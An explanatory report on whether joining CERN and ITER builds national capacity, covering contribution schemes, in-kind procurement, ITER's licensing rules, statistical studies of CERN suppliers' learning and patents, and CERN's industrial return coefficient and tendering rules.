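# How participation in CERN and ITER built national scientific and industrial capacity

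## What are CERN and ITER, and what do members pay and receive?

CERN is the European laboratory for particle physics, on the French-Swiss border near Geneva. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that seven members, including the European Union, are building in southern France. Governments share the cost of both because few could afford either alone. A country that contributes gets a say in running the machine and a right to its results. What can that country then do in its own laboratories and factories that it could not do before?

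National capacity means what a country's researchers, firms and institutions can do without the joint project, which is a stricter test than whether the machine works. A member country might gain a firm that now sells superconducting wire to other customers, or a university that can staff its own fusion programme. It might also gain very little, if the skilled people and strong firms it contributed were no more capable afterwards.

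Whether countries gain skills by joining CERN and ITER has recently become relevant outside physics. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, has examined the idea of a "CERN for AI", a laboratory in which many states would fund AI research together. If members of CERN and ITER brought skills home, members of a joint AI project might do the same, and some could use those skills in rival programmes.

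### CERN: cash according to income

Twelve states signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, and it came into force on 29 September 1954. CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 member states, the newest being Slovenia (2025), and 11 associate members, including Brazil, India, Pakistan and Türkiye. Each member state sends two delegates to the governing council and has one vote there. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* prohibits the laboratory from doing work for military requirements and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available.

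CERN's members pay in cash. CERN's *The convention is complete* explains that the convention tied each contribution to net national income over recent years, so richer countries pay more. For 2026 the members owe a total of 1,232 million Swiss francs (CHF). Associate members pay separately; Brazil pays about CHF 11 million. The contribution does not cover the whole cost of taking part. CERN spends much of its budget on accelerators such as the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring, and covers only part of the cost of the experiments. The rest comes from national funding agencies, which pay for the experiments their researchers join, whether or not the country is a member.

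Most of the people who work with CERN's machines are not its employees. *Assessment of the socio-economic benefits of CERN activities* (Rosemberg, Brown and colleagues, 2026) counts about 2,700 staff, another 1,000 graduates and fellows, and some 13,000 users. Users are researchers, engineers, technicians and students who come to do experiments while their home institutes keep paying their salaries. Some visit occasionally, and others spend more than half their time on site. The table shows CERN's contribution figures alongside user counts by home institute location from CERN (2025).

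| Country | Share of members' contributions, 2026 | CHF million, 2026 | Users, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 15.1% | 185.7 | 1,029 |
| Italy | 9.6% | 118.8 | 1,657 |
| Spain | 7.0% | 86.4 | 448 |
| Netherlands | 5.1% | 62.3 | 174 |
| Poland | 3.3% | 40.8 | 363 |
| Slovenia | 0.3% | 3.4 | 29 |
| United States | not a member | none | 2,101 |

Members that pay more to CERN do not always have more users there. Italy pays about a third less than the United Kingdom but has 60% more users, and Poland pays two-thirds of what the Netherlands pays but has twice as many. Contributing gives a country's physicists access, but how many of them use it presumably depends on what the country funds at home. A country can also get its researchers into the experiments without joining. The United States, an observer without a vote, has more users than any member state. Only members can vote,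 however, and contracts go largely to members. Rosemberg and colleagues found that non-members receive only 2 to 3% of CERN's orders on average.

### ITER: parts instead of money

ITER is meant to show that fusion, the process that powers the Sun, can work as an energy source. The machine is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a very hot gas of charged particles. Its main target is to produce at least ten times as much fusion power as the heating power that goes in, according to *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development* by Barabaschi (2025), the project's director-general.

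Europe covers 45.6% of ITER's construction cost, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States cover 9.1% each. According to ITER, members deliver nine-tenths of their contributions in kind, as finished components, systems or buildings, and each has set up a domestic agency that places the contracts with industry. *What is the European contribution to ITER?*, a fact sheet from Europe's agency, Fusion for Energy, notes a practical advantage of contributing in kind, which is that members owe the same parts even if exchange rates change.

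The larger reason for in-kind contributions is to build capacity. ITER presents the system as a way to prepare science and industry in every member for the next step, a prototype power plant. CERN's members contribute cash, and their firms then compete for contracts. People at CERN therefore watch the industrial return coefficient, which is a country's share of contract value divided by its share of contributions. An ITER member spends most of its contribution through its own agency, usually on its own firms, so it chooses which firms gain the experience.

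Votes also differ, because ITER's founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*, weights each member's vote by its contribution. The treaty requires unanimity on the most important matters, such as changes to how costs are shared. Since the United Kingdom dropped out after Brexit, ITER has honoured existing contracts with British firms and institutes but signed no new ones.

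Construction is well along. On 27 November 2026 the ITER Organization announced that seven of the nine modules that make up the reactor's core were in place, and that it expects to install the last two by the second quarter of 2027, as Luo (2026), in *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Welders will then join the sectors of the vacuum vessel into a closed ring. The dates for operation come from a plan that ITER (2024) set out in July of that year:

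- research operation from 2034
- fusion with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in 2035
- full magnetic energy in 2036
- operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel mix for a power plant, from 2039

The project was still working to this plan in June 2026, according to a statement by the ITER Council (ITER, 2026). The previous plan scheduled a brief first test in 2025 and deuterium-tritium operation in 2035. Barabaschi put the extra cost of the delay at €5 billion, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*.

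ITER has therefore run no fusion experiments and will not run any for years. Any gains its members have made so far have come from designing, making and assembling the machine.

### People, contracts and shared results

A member country can gain capacity through people who learn and move, firms that learn by filling contracts, and results and designs that all members share.

Members can gain trained people. CERN's users already have jobs at home, so they take what they learn back with them. ITER appoints its staff for terms of up to five years, and members can also lend it personnel as part of their contribution in kind. According to ITER, India has about 200 people on the site, and many more have trained there on assignments of three to five years. The country that sent them isn't guaranteed to benefit, because engineers with this experience can also find work elsewhere.

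Firms learn from contracts that require them to make things they have not made before. Between 1999 and 2024, CERN placed more than 1.3 million orders, worth CHF 14 billion, with over 30,000 suppliers in 92 countries. ITER places fewer orders, often for more unusual products. Its strongest magnets required several hundred tonnes of niobium-tin superconducting strand, but before ITER world production was only about 15 tonnes a year. Nine suppliers in six ITER members delivered almost 700 tonnes in about eight years, and output peaked at 100 tonnes a year, according to Barabaschi. Probably no other customer would have caused that expansion at that time. The peak figure does not show whether the suppliers kept the extra capacity after filling the order.

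CERN publishes its results for everyone, so a member gets no lead over a non-member from reading its papers. ITER's members have a different bargain, which US ITER, the American project office, sums up in the title of its page *~9% for 100% of ITER technology and science*. The "100%" needs explaining because the treaty treats two kinds of knowledge differently.

Under the ITER treaty, a member or contractor owns whatever it invents during ITER work. The member must give all the others an irrevocable, royalty-free licence to use the invention in publicly funded fusion research, and must offer them a licence for commercial fusion on terms no worse than it gives anyone else. If a delivered component includes knowledge that a firm had before the project or developed outside it, and ITER needs that knowledge to build, run or repair the machine, the other members also get a free research licence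 to it, except for unpublished know-how and trade secrets. The ITER Organization may use those secrets, in confidence, to build and maintain the reactor. The other members get only a promise of best efforts to sell them a licence or the finished item.

A member that pays 9.1% receives everything the project generates, but suppliers keep much of the know-how they brought with them. A country that wants that know-how has to buy it or learn it by making the part itself, so members have a reason to ask for difficult components. Some of what ITER shares with members now reaches outsiders too. In November 2025 ITER welcomed the release of its simulation software as open source and planned to publish a first volume of its design handbook, both to help private fusion companies.

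### What travels, and who can use it

Even a complete set of drawings leaves out tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The lifting of ITER's core modules illustrates this. ITER (2026) reported that in July 2026 the assembly teams took 30 hours to lower the sixth module into place, which weighed nearly 1,400 tonnes with its rig. In November they lowered the seventh in 24 hours, although it had to slide between two modules already standing, with about five centimetres to spare on each side. Nicolas Sapet, who leads the assembly of the modules, had said in June that the learning curve was arriving sooner than expected, and ITER's *Sector module lift* quotes him crediting the teams' experience. A new crew with the same procedures would probably take closer to 30 hours at first. Part of the improvement came from a better assembly sequence, which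 can be written down, so the hours illustrate tacit knowledge but don't measure it. This kind of skill moves with the people who have it, who in this case are in Provence.

How much a country learns from a joint project also depends on its absorptive capacity, the existing skill that a firm or country needs before it can learn from others. When India joined ITER in 2005, it had been running its own tokamak, Aditya, since 1989. It therefore had physicists who could read a fusion design, question it and explain the purpose of a specification to an Indian manufacturer. ITER describes India's home programme as the foundation of India's part in the project. A country without such a programme could hold the same licences and have nobody able to use them. If this holds generally, joint projects will do most for countries that are already fairly capable, which are also the countries most likely to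 have improved without help.

A spillover is a benefit that reaches people or firms beyond the work that somebody paid for. For example, CERN and its partners developed White Rabbit for CERN's accelerators and released the design openly. The system synchronises devices on a fibre-optic network to within a billionth of a second. Rosemberg and colleagues describe how stock exchanges now use it to timestamp trades, telecommunications companies are trying it out, and several European countries are building national networks with it. Because anyone can use an open design, this kind of spillover can be worth a great deal to the world without giving the members who paid for it any advantage over other countries.

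### Counts and counterfactuals

Governments and project offices often report total contracts won, tonnes delivered and people trained. These totals are easy to collect but are poor measures of capacity. Most of CERN's orders are for less than CHF 10,000, while those above CHF 400,000 account for half of the spending. A significant part of the spending goes on services at the site, including heating, temporary staff and administration, and a table of contract values does not distinguish these from purchases such as magnets.

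Selection makes it even harder to tell how much CERN contributed to the later success of its staff and suppliers. Almost 19,000 people applied for jobs at CERN in 2024 and it hired 167, less than 1%. People this carefully selected would mostly have done well elsewhere. The later careers of the more than 10,000 members of CERN's alumni network reflect both what they learned there and the qualities they arrived with. Similarly, a company that can win an order for precision magnets was probably already good at precision engineering.

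A typical report on China's deliveries to ITER, in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, lists more than 1,600 tonnes of magnet supports, 18 key tasks that China has taken on, and over 100 Chinese scientists who have gone to France. The project's Chinese leader concludes that China is now at the forefront in superconducting magnets and several other fields. That may well be true. The figures show that Chinese institutes could make the parts by the time they delivered them, but not what they could make before, or what China's own fusion programme would have taught them in the same years.

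Measuring the effect of participation requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without it. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they look for a similar group that did not take part. If suppliers' sales rise by 20% over five years while sales at similar firms rise by 6%, the contracts account for at most 14 percentage points of the increase. Researchers who looked only at suppliers would attribute all 20 points to the contracts.

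Rosemberg and colleagues compared 815 firms that received a first order from CERN between 2016 and 2024 with firms that had never supplied CERN, matched by country, narrow industry, type of firm, and size in the year before the order. The suppliers' turnover was 14% higher, on average, within five years of the first order. In a separate survey by CERN's procurement group, 73% of the suppliers who answered reported increased sales. The survey is weaker evidence because many firms increase their sales anyway and only about a third of the suppliers replied.

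Of two firms matched on their accounts, one may have better engineers or a more ambitious owner, and so be more likely to bid for work at CERN. Some of the 14% may therefore reflect differences that existed before the firms won any CERN contracts.

The comparison with matched firms estimates how suppliers would have done without a CERN order. A treasury that pays CHF 186 million a year, as Britain does, may care more about what would have happened if it had spent the same money on laboratories and research contracts at home, which this comparison doesn't measure.

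The method mostly doesn't work for whole countries. There are thousands of firms to match, but ITER has only seven members, and a country like India has no close match among those that stayed out. The evidence has to come from comparing what each country's institutes and firms could make before their first ITER contract with what they went on to build or sell without ITER.

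## Do CERN contracts make firms more capable?

Studies of CERN's suppliers provide the best statistical evidence on whether joint projects build capacity. They suggest that firms that develop something new with CERN's engineers become more capable, usually after several years, while firms that sell CERN standard goods mostly do not. The size of the effect is uncertain because strong firms are more likely to win CERN's orders.

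### From an order to a new product

CERN often needs equipment that nobody sells. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), it asked a Dutch aluminium company to design and make a support structure for the cryostats, the insulated vessels that keep the machine's magnets at 1.9 degrees above absolute zero. With no earlier work to draw on, the company had to research how to treat aluminium at such temperatures and pay for special manufacturing equipment. Bastianin, Castelnovo and colleagues (2019) describe this case in *Technological Learning and Innovation Gestation Lags at the Frontier of Science*, along with that of a German company that worked with CERN's staff for 53 weeks to design, build and deliver a new type of furnace.

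In contracts like these, the specification keeps changing after the firm signs. The firm's engineers meet repeatedly with CERN's, build prototypes and revise the design when something fails. Florio, Giffoni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Big Science, Learning and Innovation* that CERN has often tested prototypes for its suppliers, which makes the order less risky for them. By the time it delivers, the firm has staff who have solved the problem, and perhaps new machines and stricter quality checks.

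CERN's policy is to keep any intellectual property that a supply contract generates, according to *Overcoming the innovation threshold through innovative public procurement* (Bastianin, Castelnovo and Zirulia, 2025). The firm therefore gains mostly tacit knowledge. It still has to work out who else might want something similar and pay for the research that turns an accelerator part into a product for a hospital or a factory. Some firms never find another customer because what they learned to make is useful only in accelerators.

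In *The economic impact of technological procurement for large-scale research infrastructures*, Castelnovo, Florio and colleagues start from the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that people learn by trying to solve problems, and that solving the same problem again teaches them less each time. If he was right, firms should learn a lot from CERN's orders when the product is new to them and very little when they already make it.

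### Learning, reputation or revenue

A supplier could also grow after a CERN order because its reputation improved, even if it learned nothing. An Austrian software company told interviewers that CERN scientists recommended its control system when they returned to their national institutes. This helped it win ITER and cancer-treatment centres in Austria and Italy as customers. The work need not be difficult. In a survey that CERN (2025) published, a supplier that had worked only on administrative IT projects reported that its clients and employees were still very impressed that it had CERN as a client.

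The supplier might also simply have more money. A large order from any customer can pay for a machine or a research team that the firm could not otherwise afford.

These explanations lead to different predictions for a firm that sells CERN ordinary furniture or cable. If gains come from learning, the firm's patents and productivity should not rise, because it has solved no new problem. If gains come from reputation, the firm should win new customers fairly soon, and almost as easily as a maker of custom magnets does. If gains come from revenue, they should start when CERN pays and depend on the size of the order.

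Learning is the explanation that matters most for national capacity. A firm that wins a customer because of CERN's name may be no more capable than before, and may only be taking that customer from a competitor, perhaps in the same country. Extra revenue can build capacity, but a government could provide that revenue by placing the same order at home.

### What suppliers report

The early evidence came from supplier surveys. Bianchi-Streit and colleagues (1984) used answers from 160 suppliers to estimate that each franc of CERN orders led to about three francs of added sales and cost savings. Autio and colleagues (2003) surveyed 154 suppliers that accounted for about half of CERN's procurement budget between 1997 and 2001. According to a summary by Castelnovo and colleagues, 38% of these firms had designed new products, 44% reported technological learning and 13% had set up new research teams.

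Autio and colleagues also found that almost all the suppliers valued CERN as a marketing reference, but new products and technological learning were concentrated among those that dealt with CERN often and had built up trust. In 2017, Florio and colleagues surveyed 669 suppliers and found a similar pattern. Close cooperation with CERN was associated with significantly better performance, measured by sales, profits and new activities such as research units, while arm's-length sales had a more modest effect. The gains also depended heavily on the supplier's absorptive capacity, and some reached the supplier's own subcontractors.

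CERN ran its own survey in November 2024 and received answers from 502 of 1,569 suppliers. The table compares the three surveys.

| Share of suppliers that | 2003 study | 2017 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| developed new products | 38% | 42% | 47% |
| learned technically | 44% | 55% | 70% |
| entered or found new markets | 17% | 18% | 52% |

CERN's conclusion that its impact on suppliers has grown since 2017 is probably too generous. The share of firms reporting new markets hardly changed in the years up to 2017 and then almost tripled, which looks more like a change in who answered, or in how they understood the question, than a change in what CERN does for firms. CERN itself notes that the 2017 survey went to firms that helped build the LHC, while the 2024 survey went to firms that had recently received more than CHF 50,000. Suppliers with good experiences may also be more likely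 to reply. CERN raised the response rate to 44% in its next survey, in 2026, with 455 valid answers from 1,045 suppliers, according to its *Impact and Testimonials*.

The surveys are more useful for showing which benefits suppliers notice. In the 2024 survey, 63% of firms used CERN as a marketing reference, and their written comments praised reputation (21.5%) slightly more often than learning and challenging projects (20.2%). In 28 face-to-face interviews that Bastianin and colleagues draw on, 75% of firms reported a high effect on technical know-how and 64% on reputation, but the effects on sales and new customers were weaker. Suppliers clearly benefit from both learning and reputation, but neither automatically leads to more business.

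### Accounts before and after the first order

In a 2018 study, Castelnovo and colleagues used suppliers' financial accounts instead of their opinions. CERN gave them its records of 1,296 suppliers that received LHC orders above CHF 10,000 between 1995 and 2008. They found usable accounts for about 360 of these firms, covering 1991 to 2014, and looked at how each firm's figures changed after its first order.

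They tested whether a CERN order led a firm to do more research, the research to patents, the patents to higher productivity, and the productivity to revenue and profit. Because they compared each firm with its own past, fixed differences between firms, such as a good location, could not produce the result. They also adjusted for the year, industry, country and state of the economy.

All the measures in the chain rose after a firm's first order. They rose more for firms with high-tech orders, and most of the estimates for suppliers of off-the-shelf products were not statistically significant. This pattern would be expected if firms learned from the work, whereas reputation and revenue alone should have helped off-the-shelf suppliers too. However, high-tech orders may have been larger, so revenue could explain part of the difference.

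All of the firms in the study eventually became CERN suppliers, so Castelnovo and colleagues could not compare them with firms that never did. If firms tend to win their first order when they are already expanding, their results would have improved afterwards even without CERN. Castelnovo and colleagues therefore describe their main result as a correlation.

### How long learning takes

Bastianin and colleagues (2019) examined when patents appear among the same LHC suppliers. They tracked 100 firms from 1993 to 2006, all of which had filed at least one patent at some point. Because the firms received their first orders in different years, those still waiting for an order could be compared with those that already had one.

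Firms showed a clear increase in patents only five to eight years after their first CERN order. During that period, they filed roughly 2.6 to 3.4 times as many patents as they otherwise would have, after adjusting for size, research spending, industry and other factors. After eight years, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Some of this increase results from how the sample was chosen, because a firm with no patents before its first order was included only if it filed one later. Bastianin and colleagues repeated the analysis with 263 firms, including many that had never patented, and report that their conclusions held. Patenting was already about 77% higher in the year of the first order, too early for the firms to have learned much. That estimate is statistically weak, but it could mean that some firms already had inventions to patent when they won their orders.

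The delay is evidence against the revenue explanation. Earlier studies of ordinary companies found that research spending leads to a patent application in about a year, so if CERN's money had merely paid for more of the usual research, the patents should have come sooner. A delay of five years or more is easier to explain if firms first have to learn an unfamiliar technology and then find another use for it.

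### First patents

A firm's first patent is a better sign of new capability than a later one, because a firm that has never innovated must first pay for people and equipment without knowing whether it will earn a return. In 2025 Bastianin and colleagues studied 741 LHC suppliers that had filed no patents before 1995. About a fifth of them (158) filed their first patent after they began working for CERN.

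The first comparison was between CERN suppliers and firms that became suppliers later. The chance of filing a first patent rose between three and seven years after the first order. The estimated increase was largest in the sixth year, at about 9% above the chance in other years. The chance did not change significantly in the two years before the order, which is some evidence that the firms were not already about to start patenting.

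The effect came from small and medium-sized firms. Bastianin and colleagues found no significant effect among large firms in any year. The effect also came mainly from firms with high-tech orders. CERN's experts grade orders from 1 (off the shelf) to 5 (joint design at the technological frontier), and the study's high-tech group covers grades 3 to 5. Grade 3 goods are mostly off the shelf but need careful specification, so the group includes some fairly standard products.

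Firms with orders below the median value also became more likely to patent. Bastianin and colleagues take this as evidence that the firms were not just spending CERN's money on research they could not previously afford. This finding and the delay make learning the most plausible explanation for the patents.

#### The comparison with American and Japanese firms

Bastianin and colleagues then matched 640 suppliers with 2,968 firms in the United States and Japan that had never received LHC orders. They matched firms by industry, size, year of incorporation and the number of patents per person in their region. They chose these two countries because CERN buys almost entirely from its member states, so an American or Japanese firm's lack of orders reflects its location rather than its quality.

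Their model estimates the hazard, which here means the chance that a firm with no patents files its first one in a given year. In simplified form:

hazard = baseline × exp(0.881 × supplier − 0.285 × after + 0.439 × supplier × after)

"Supplier" is 1 for a CERN supplier and 0 for a matched firm. "After" is 1 for both a supplier and its matched firm in the years after the supplier's first order. The coefficient of 0.439 measures CERN's effect because it applies only to suppliers after their first order.

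The coefficient of 0.439 corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 1.55 (its exponential), which means that the contract raised the yearly chance of a first patent by about 55%. If 2 in 100 such firms would otherwise have started patenting in a year, about 3 in 100 did so with a CERN contract. The standard error of 0.208 gives a wide 95% confidence interval for the ratio, from about 1.03, which is almost no effect, to 2.3. Bastianin and colleagues mark the result as significant at the 1% level, but these figures imply a p-value of about 0.035. With more matches per supplier or more adjustments, the ratio ranges up to 1.86.

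The coefficient of 0.881 means that suppliers were already about 2.4 times as likely as the matched firms to file a first patent before they had worked for CERN. After the order, they were about 3.7 times as likely. Someone who compared the two groups only after the order would attribute the whole gap to CERN, although most of it existed beforehand.

Some of that early gap may come from how Bastianin and colleagues chose the firms. They dropped only those suppliers that had patented before 1995, but dropped any matched firm that had patented before the year of the supplier's first order. As they describe the rules, a supplier that filed its first patent in 1999 and received its first order in 2003 could stay in the study, while an American firm matched to it that also filed its first patent in 1999 could not.

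The unequal rule probably does not exaggerate CERN's effect. It makes the suppliers' early lead look bigger, and the method counts only the increase in that lead, so the estimate should, if anything, be too low. But the rule also removed nearly all the matched firms' early patents, so researchers can't do the usual check that suppliers and matched firms were on similar paths before the order.

The matching is also rough. Bastianin and colleagues had no financial accounts for the American and Japanese firms and no measure of how innovative each firm was, so they used the region's patents as a substitute, which they acknowledge may affect the quality of the matches. They also state that the groups did not differ in average age, but they report a p-value below 0.05, which would normally indicate a difference. And if small European firms took up patenting faster than American and Japanese ones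 for reasons unrelated to CERN, the estimated effect of CERN would include that difference.

### Suppliers since 2016

Most of this research uses the same list of LHC suppliers, so the papers confirm one another less than their number suggests. Rosemberg and colleagues offer a fresh test with their 815 newer suppliers. Besides turnover, which grew 14% more than at matched firms, they compared other measures:

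- patent stock: 15% higher than at matched firms
- intangible assets: 63% higher
- employment: 13% higher
- tangible assets, such as buildings and machines: 27% higher

Firms' intangible assets rose within a year of their first order, and their patents rose after about four years. The patent delay is within the three-to-seven-year range for the LHC suppliers. This similarity between two different groups of firms is encouraging. However, firms that received their first order after about 2020 have not had time to show a four-year effect, so the patent result depends on firms with earlier orders.

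Employment grew almost as much as turnover, so sales per worker hardly changed on average. These firms seem to have become larger without becoming much more productive, at least within five years. Turnover also includes CERN's payments, so part of the 14% may come from the CERN order and those that followed it. Rosemberg and colleagues do not separate these orders from sales to new customers.

The 63% rise in intangible assets is weaker evidence of learning than it appears. Economists use intangible assets as a stand-in for research spending, which few firms publish. In the company database that these studies use, the category includes research and development costs, but also the costs of setting up a company and goodwill, which is the amount a firm pays for another business above the value of its assets. A firm can therefore increase its intangible assets by taking over a competitor. Many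 small firms start with few intangible assets, so a modest sum can produce a large percentage rise. The rise also came within one year, which is very fast for knowledge that takes four years to lead to a patent. It probably shows that firms started spending on development, and the patents are better evidence that they learned from it.

For individual suppliers, the benefits of learning are hard to separate from those of reputation. 2M Kablo, a Turkish maker of low-voltage cables that has supplied CERN since 2019, reports gains in technical expertise, quality standards and credibility with foreign customers. Meeting a demanding customer's standards may therefore teach a firm something even when its product is as ordinary as low-voltage cable. Advafab, a Finnish maker of radiation sensors, increased its revenue by 270% in a decade and won other research laboratories as customers. Rosemberg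 and colleagues attribute new markets mainly to CERN's prestige and link new products to technical learning.

### Were the suppliers better to begin with?

Selection is the most serious problem for all these studies, because matching cannot show which firm has the better engineers. Rosemberg and colleagues also did not match firms by earlier patents or growth, which might have given some indication of their engineers' ability.

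Some suppliers had this kind of advantage from the start. One Spanish firm, which made magnet components for the LHC, was co-founded by its technical director, a former senior engineer at CERN. Former doctoral students who had worked on a CERN experiment founded another Spanish supplier, which had ten employees. Bastianin and colleagues rightly present these cases as transfers of skill from CERN to industry. But the founders brought the skills to the firms rather than gaining them through the contracts, and the firms might have done well selling to other customers.

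Bastianin and colleagues have reasonable answers to part of this objection. They argue that a firm with a finished invention would probably patent it before showing it to CERN, because it might otherwise have to disclose the details. They also found that patenting did not rise in the two years before the order, which counts against the idea that CERN only picks firms about to make a breakthrough. And if selection explained everything, it is not obvious why the effect should take years to appear and then fade. None of this rules out a slower kind of selection, in which ambitious firms hire good engineers, bid for difficult contracts and begin to patent a few years later.

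CERN also has an interest in the results, because it asks governments to pay for its machines. The 2025 paper's three authors all contributed to a study for the Future Circular Collider, CERN's proposed successor to the LHC, and that study helped fund the 2019 paper. One of the 2018 paper's authors worked at CERN. A CERN staff member chaired the committee that monitored the work of Rosemberg and colleagues, and other CERN staff sat on it. Florio and colleagues state that their paper does not represent CERN's official views.

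These ties are a reason for caution, though probably not for dismissing the findings. Researchers depend on CERN for the list of suppliers and orders, but they take firms' accounts and patents from databases independent of CERN. They have also published results that CERN would have little reason to advertise, including the weak effects for standard goods. A repeat of the analysis by a group with no connection to CERN would still help.

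### Orders that teach, and what they cost

In *Does CERN procurement result in innovation?*, Åberg and Bengtson (2015) studied 14 Swedish suppliers. Bastianin and colleagues, summarising the study, report that these firms developed new products and processes mostly when CERN had invited them to help develop something it could not buy off the shelf. This agrees with the statistics, but it also limits how far the average results apply, because an ordinary CERN purchase order does not seem to do much for a firm's ability to innovate.

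Few CERN orders require firms to develop anything new. In 2025 CERN placed 29,300 orders and had 29 research and development collaborations. Some ordinary contracts also involve joint design, so the number of collaborations understates how many firms learn. Still, a member state that wants to build capacity should care more about how many of its firms' contracts require new development than about the contracts' total value.

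Development orders can also harm a firm. One Italian supplier lost money because it had to invest in research before CERN had settled its exact requirements. A manufacturer of superconducting cable, which has supplied three generations of CERN accelerators, did not find the orders particularly profitable and had to cut jobs after delivering them. Florio and colleagues cite earlier research in which the technical demands of large laboratories drove a few firms into bankruptcy. Studies that need several years of accounts may miss such failures, which would make the average effect look better than it was.

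A Swiss vacuum company that has worked with CERN since the 1960s now considers the size and schedule of each order before bidding. An Italian supplier reported that easier orders often bring higher profits, but that it learns more from customised ones. Firms that have to watch their profits may therefore avoid the contracts from which their country would learn most.

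## Which countries get CERN's industrial benefits?

Only some CERN contracts make firms more capable, so a member state's gain depends on which contracts its firms win as well as how many. Firms in France and Switzerland, the two countries that host CERN, have won more than half of its orders by value since 1999. Germany and the United Kingdom paid the most into CERN's budget over that period, but their firms' share of orders has been much smaller than the countries' share of contributions. CERN's rules to correct this imbalance are meant to spread spending, and they do little to spread the contracts that firms learn from.

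### How CERN chooses suppliers

CERN normally gives a contract to the lowest bidder that meets its requirements. It can also choose the bid that offers the best value for money, which lets it weigh environmental and technical merits against price. Until June 2024, the Finance Committee, where member states are represented, had to approve that method in advance. A reform that month ended the requirement and doubled most of the spending thresholds, which dated from 1965, according to Hartley, in *Streamlined procurement now helps us all*. The current thresholds are:

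- below CHF 2,000, staff can place orders themselves
- from CHF 10,000, CERN needs three bids
- from CHF 400,000, it must survey the market and then issue a formal invitation to tender
- from CHF 1.5 million, the Finance Committee must approve a competitive tender

CERN's *Selection and Adjudication Criteria for Supply Contracts* (2025) also limits who may bid. The number of firms CERN invites from a country depends partly on how much the country contributes and how much CERN business its firms have already had.

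### The industrial return coefficient

CERN calculates each country's industrial return coefficient for supplies over the previous four calendar years. A country that pays 10% of the budget and receives 5% of the spending on supplies has a coefficient of 0.5. CERN calls a country "well balanced" at 1.0 or above. It calculates a separate coefficient, with a threshold of 0.4, for services that firms provide on its site for several years, such as cleaning and maintenance. The threshold is presumably lower because these services are hard to run from a distant country.

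Countries cannot all have coefficients above 1. Shares of spending and shares of contributions each add up to 100%, so the average coefficient, weighted by contributions, must be 1. If Switzerland is far above 1, others must be below it. According to CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses*, only seven of the 25 member states are well balanced for supplies in the year to February 2027: Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Estonia, France, Italy, Spain and Switzerland. Norway and Israel are the only countries below 0.4.

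According to CERN's *Annual Procurement Report 2025*, the supply coefficient excludes electricity and other utilities, on-site services, orders below CHF 2,000, goods from non-member states and anything CERN buys with outside money. The last exclusion matters for national capacity because it leaves out some of CERN's most advanced purchases. The experiments, not CERN's own budget, pay for most of the sensors, chips and detector modules that CERN orders.

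CERN credits supplies to the country where a firm makes or last substantially transforms them. A machine built in Brno and sold by a dealer in Geneva counts as Czech. A country's coefficient can change even when its firms' sales don't. Britain's coefficient for supplies jumped in 2017 because CERN stopped including utilities, which British firms could hardly provide.

### Help for countries with low returns

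CERN has two main ways to raise a low coefficient. The first is alignment, which applies to contracts above CHF 100,000. Suppose the three lowest bids are CHF 1 million from a Swiss firm, CHF 1.15 million from a British firm and CHF 1.19 million from a Norwegian firm. The British and Norwegian bids are within 20% of the Swiss bid, and both countries are poorly balanced. CERN therefore offers the contract to the British firm if it will match the Swiss price. If the British firm refuses, CERN makes the same offer to the Norwegian firm. The Swiss firm wins only if both refuse.

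Alignment costs CERN nothing, because the firm that matches the price bears the cost. In the example, the British firm has to cut its price by 13%. Brown, Simmonds and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Evaluation of the benefits that the UK has derived from CERN* that British suppliers have a median profit margin of 9.6% before interest, tax and depreciation. A firm with that margin would lose money on the contract unless it had padded its bid. It might still accept for the experience or the reputation, but a small firm can't do that often.

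The second is limited tendering, in which CERN invites bids only for goods from countries with low returns. Before the 2024 reform, CERN could do this only for countries with a return coefficient below 0.4. In *Proposed changes to the Procurement Rules*, Cristina Lara, CERN's head of procurement, listed the resulting "yo-yo effect" as a weakness, because a country that rose above 0.4 lost the help that had got it there. CERN can now use limited tendering for the 12 countries with the lowest coefficients, which in 2026 include the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway.

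CERN has used limited tendering sparingly. According to Lara, it used the procedure for none of its 114 price enquiries in 2020 and 14 of 150 in 2022. CERN expects the wider rule to cover at most a quarter of tendering procedures and less than 15% of their value, according to its *Guidelines for Limited Tendering*. *Draft of recommendations for improvement to the industrial return at CERN*, a 2018 CERN working paper, says that CERN usually chose limited tendering for smaller purchases that were neither strategic nor very complex.

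That choice makes sense if the aim is to introduce new firms to CERN, but it lets a country improve its coefficient by selling mostly simple goods. Firms seem to learn most from technically demanding orders, and neither correction gives a country more of these.

CERN sometimes pays firms directly to develop new capabilities. Few firms in its member states can make high-power radio-frequency equipment for accelerators, so in 2025 CERN placed research and development orders partly to increase competition among suppliers. A few orders like these could help a country's industry more than a large rise in its return coefficient.

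### Twenty-six years of orders

*The Global Value Chains of CERN Procurement* (Streicher and Gabelberger, 2025), a study CERN commissioned from the Austrian Institute of Economic Research (WIFO), contains the longest record of where CERN's procurement money went. The table shows averages for 1999 to 2024 from its data. "Manufactured goods" covers the six largest groups of manufactured products, including electronics, electrical equipment, machinery and metals.

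| Country | Share of contributions | Share of contracts | Contracts ÷ contributions | Share of manufactured goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 3.6% | 25.3% | 7.0 | 22% |
| France | 14.7% | 28.9% | 2.0 | 22% |
| Italy | 11.1% | 6.7% | 0.60 | 11% |
| United Kingdom | 15.4% | 6.2% | 0.40 | 5% |
| Germany | 20.5% | 7.0% | 0.34 | 12% |
| Norway | 2.3% | 0.4% | 0.17 | under 1% |

A country with a ratio of 1 would still receive orders worth only about half of what it paid, because orders averaged CHF 573 million a year while contributions averaged CHF 1,089 million.

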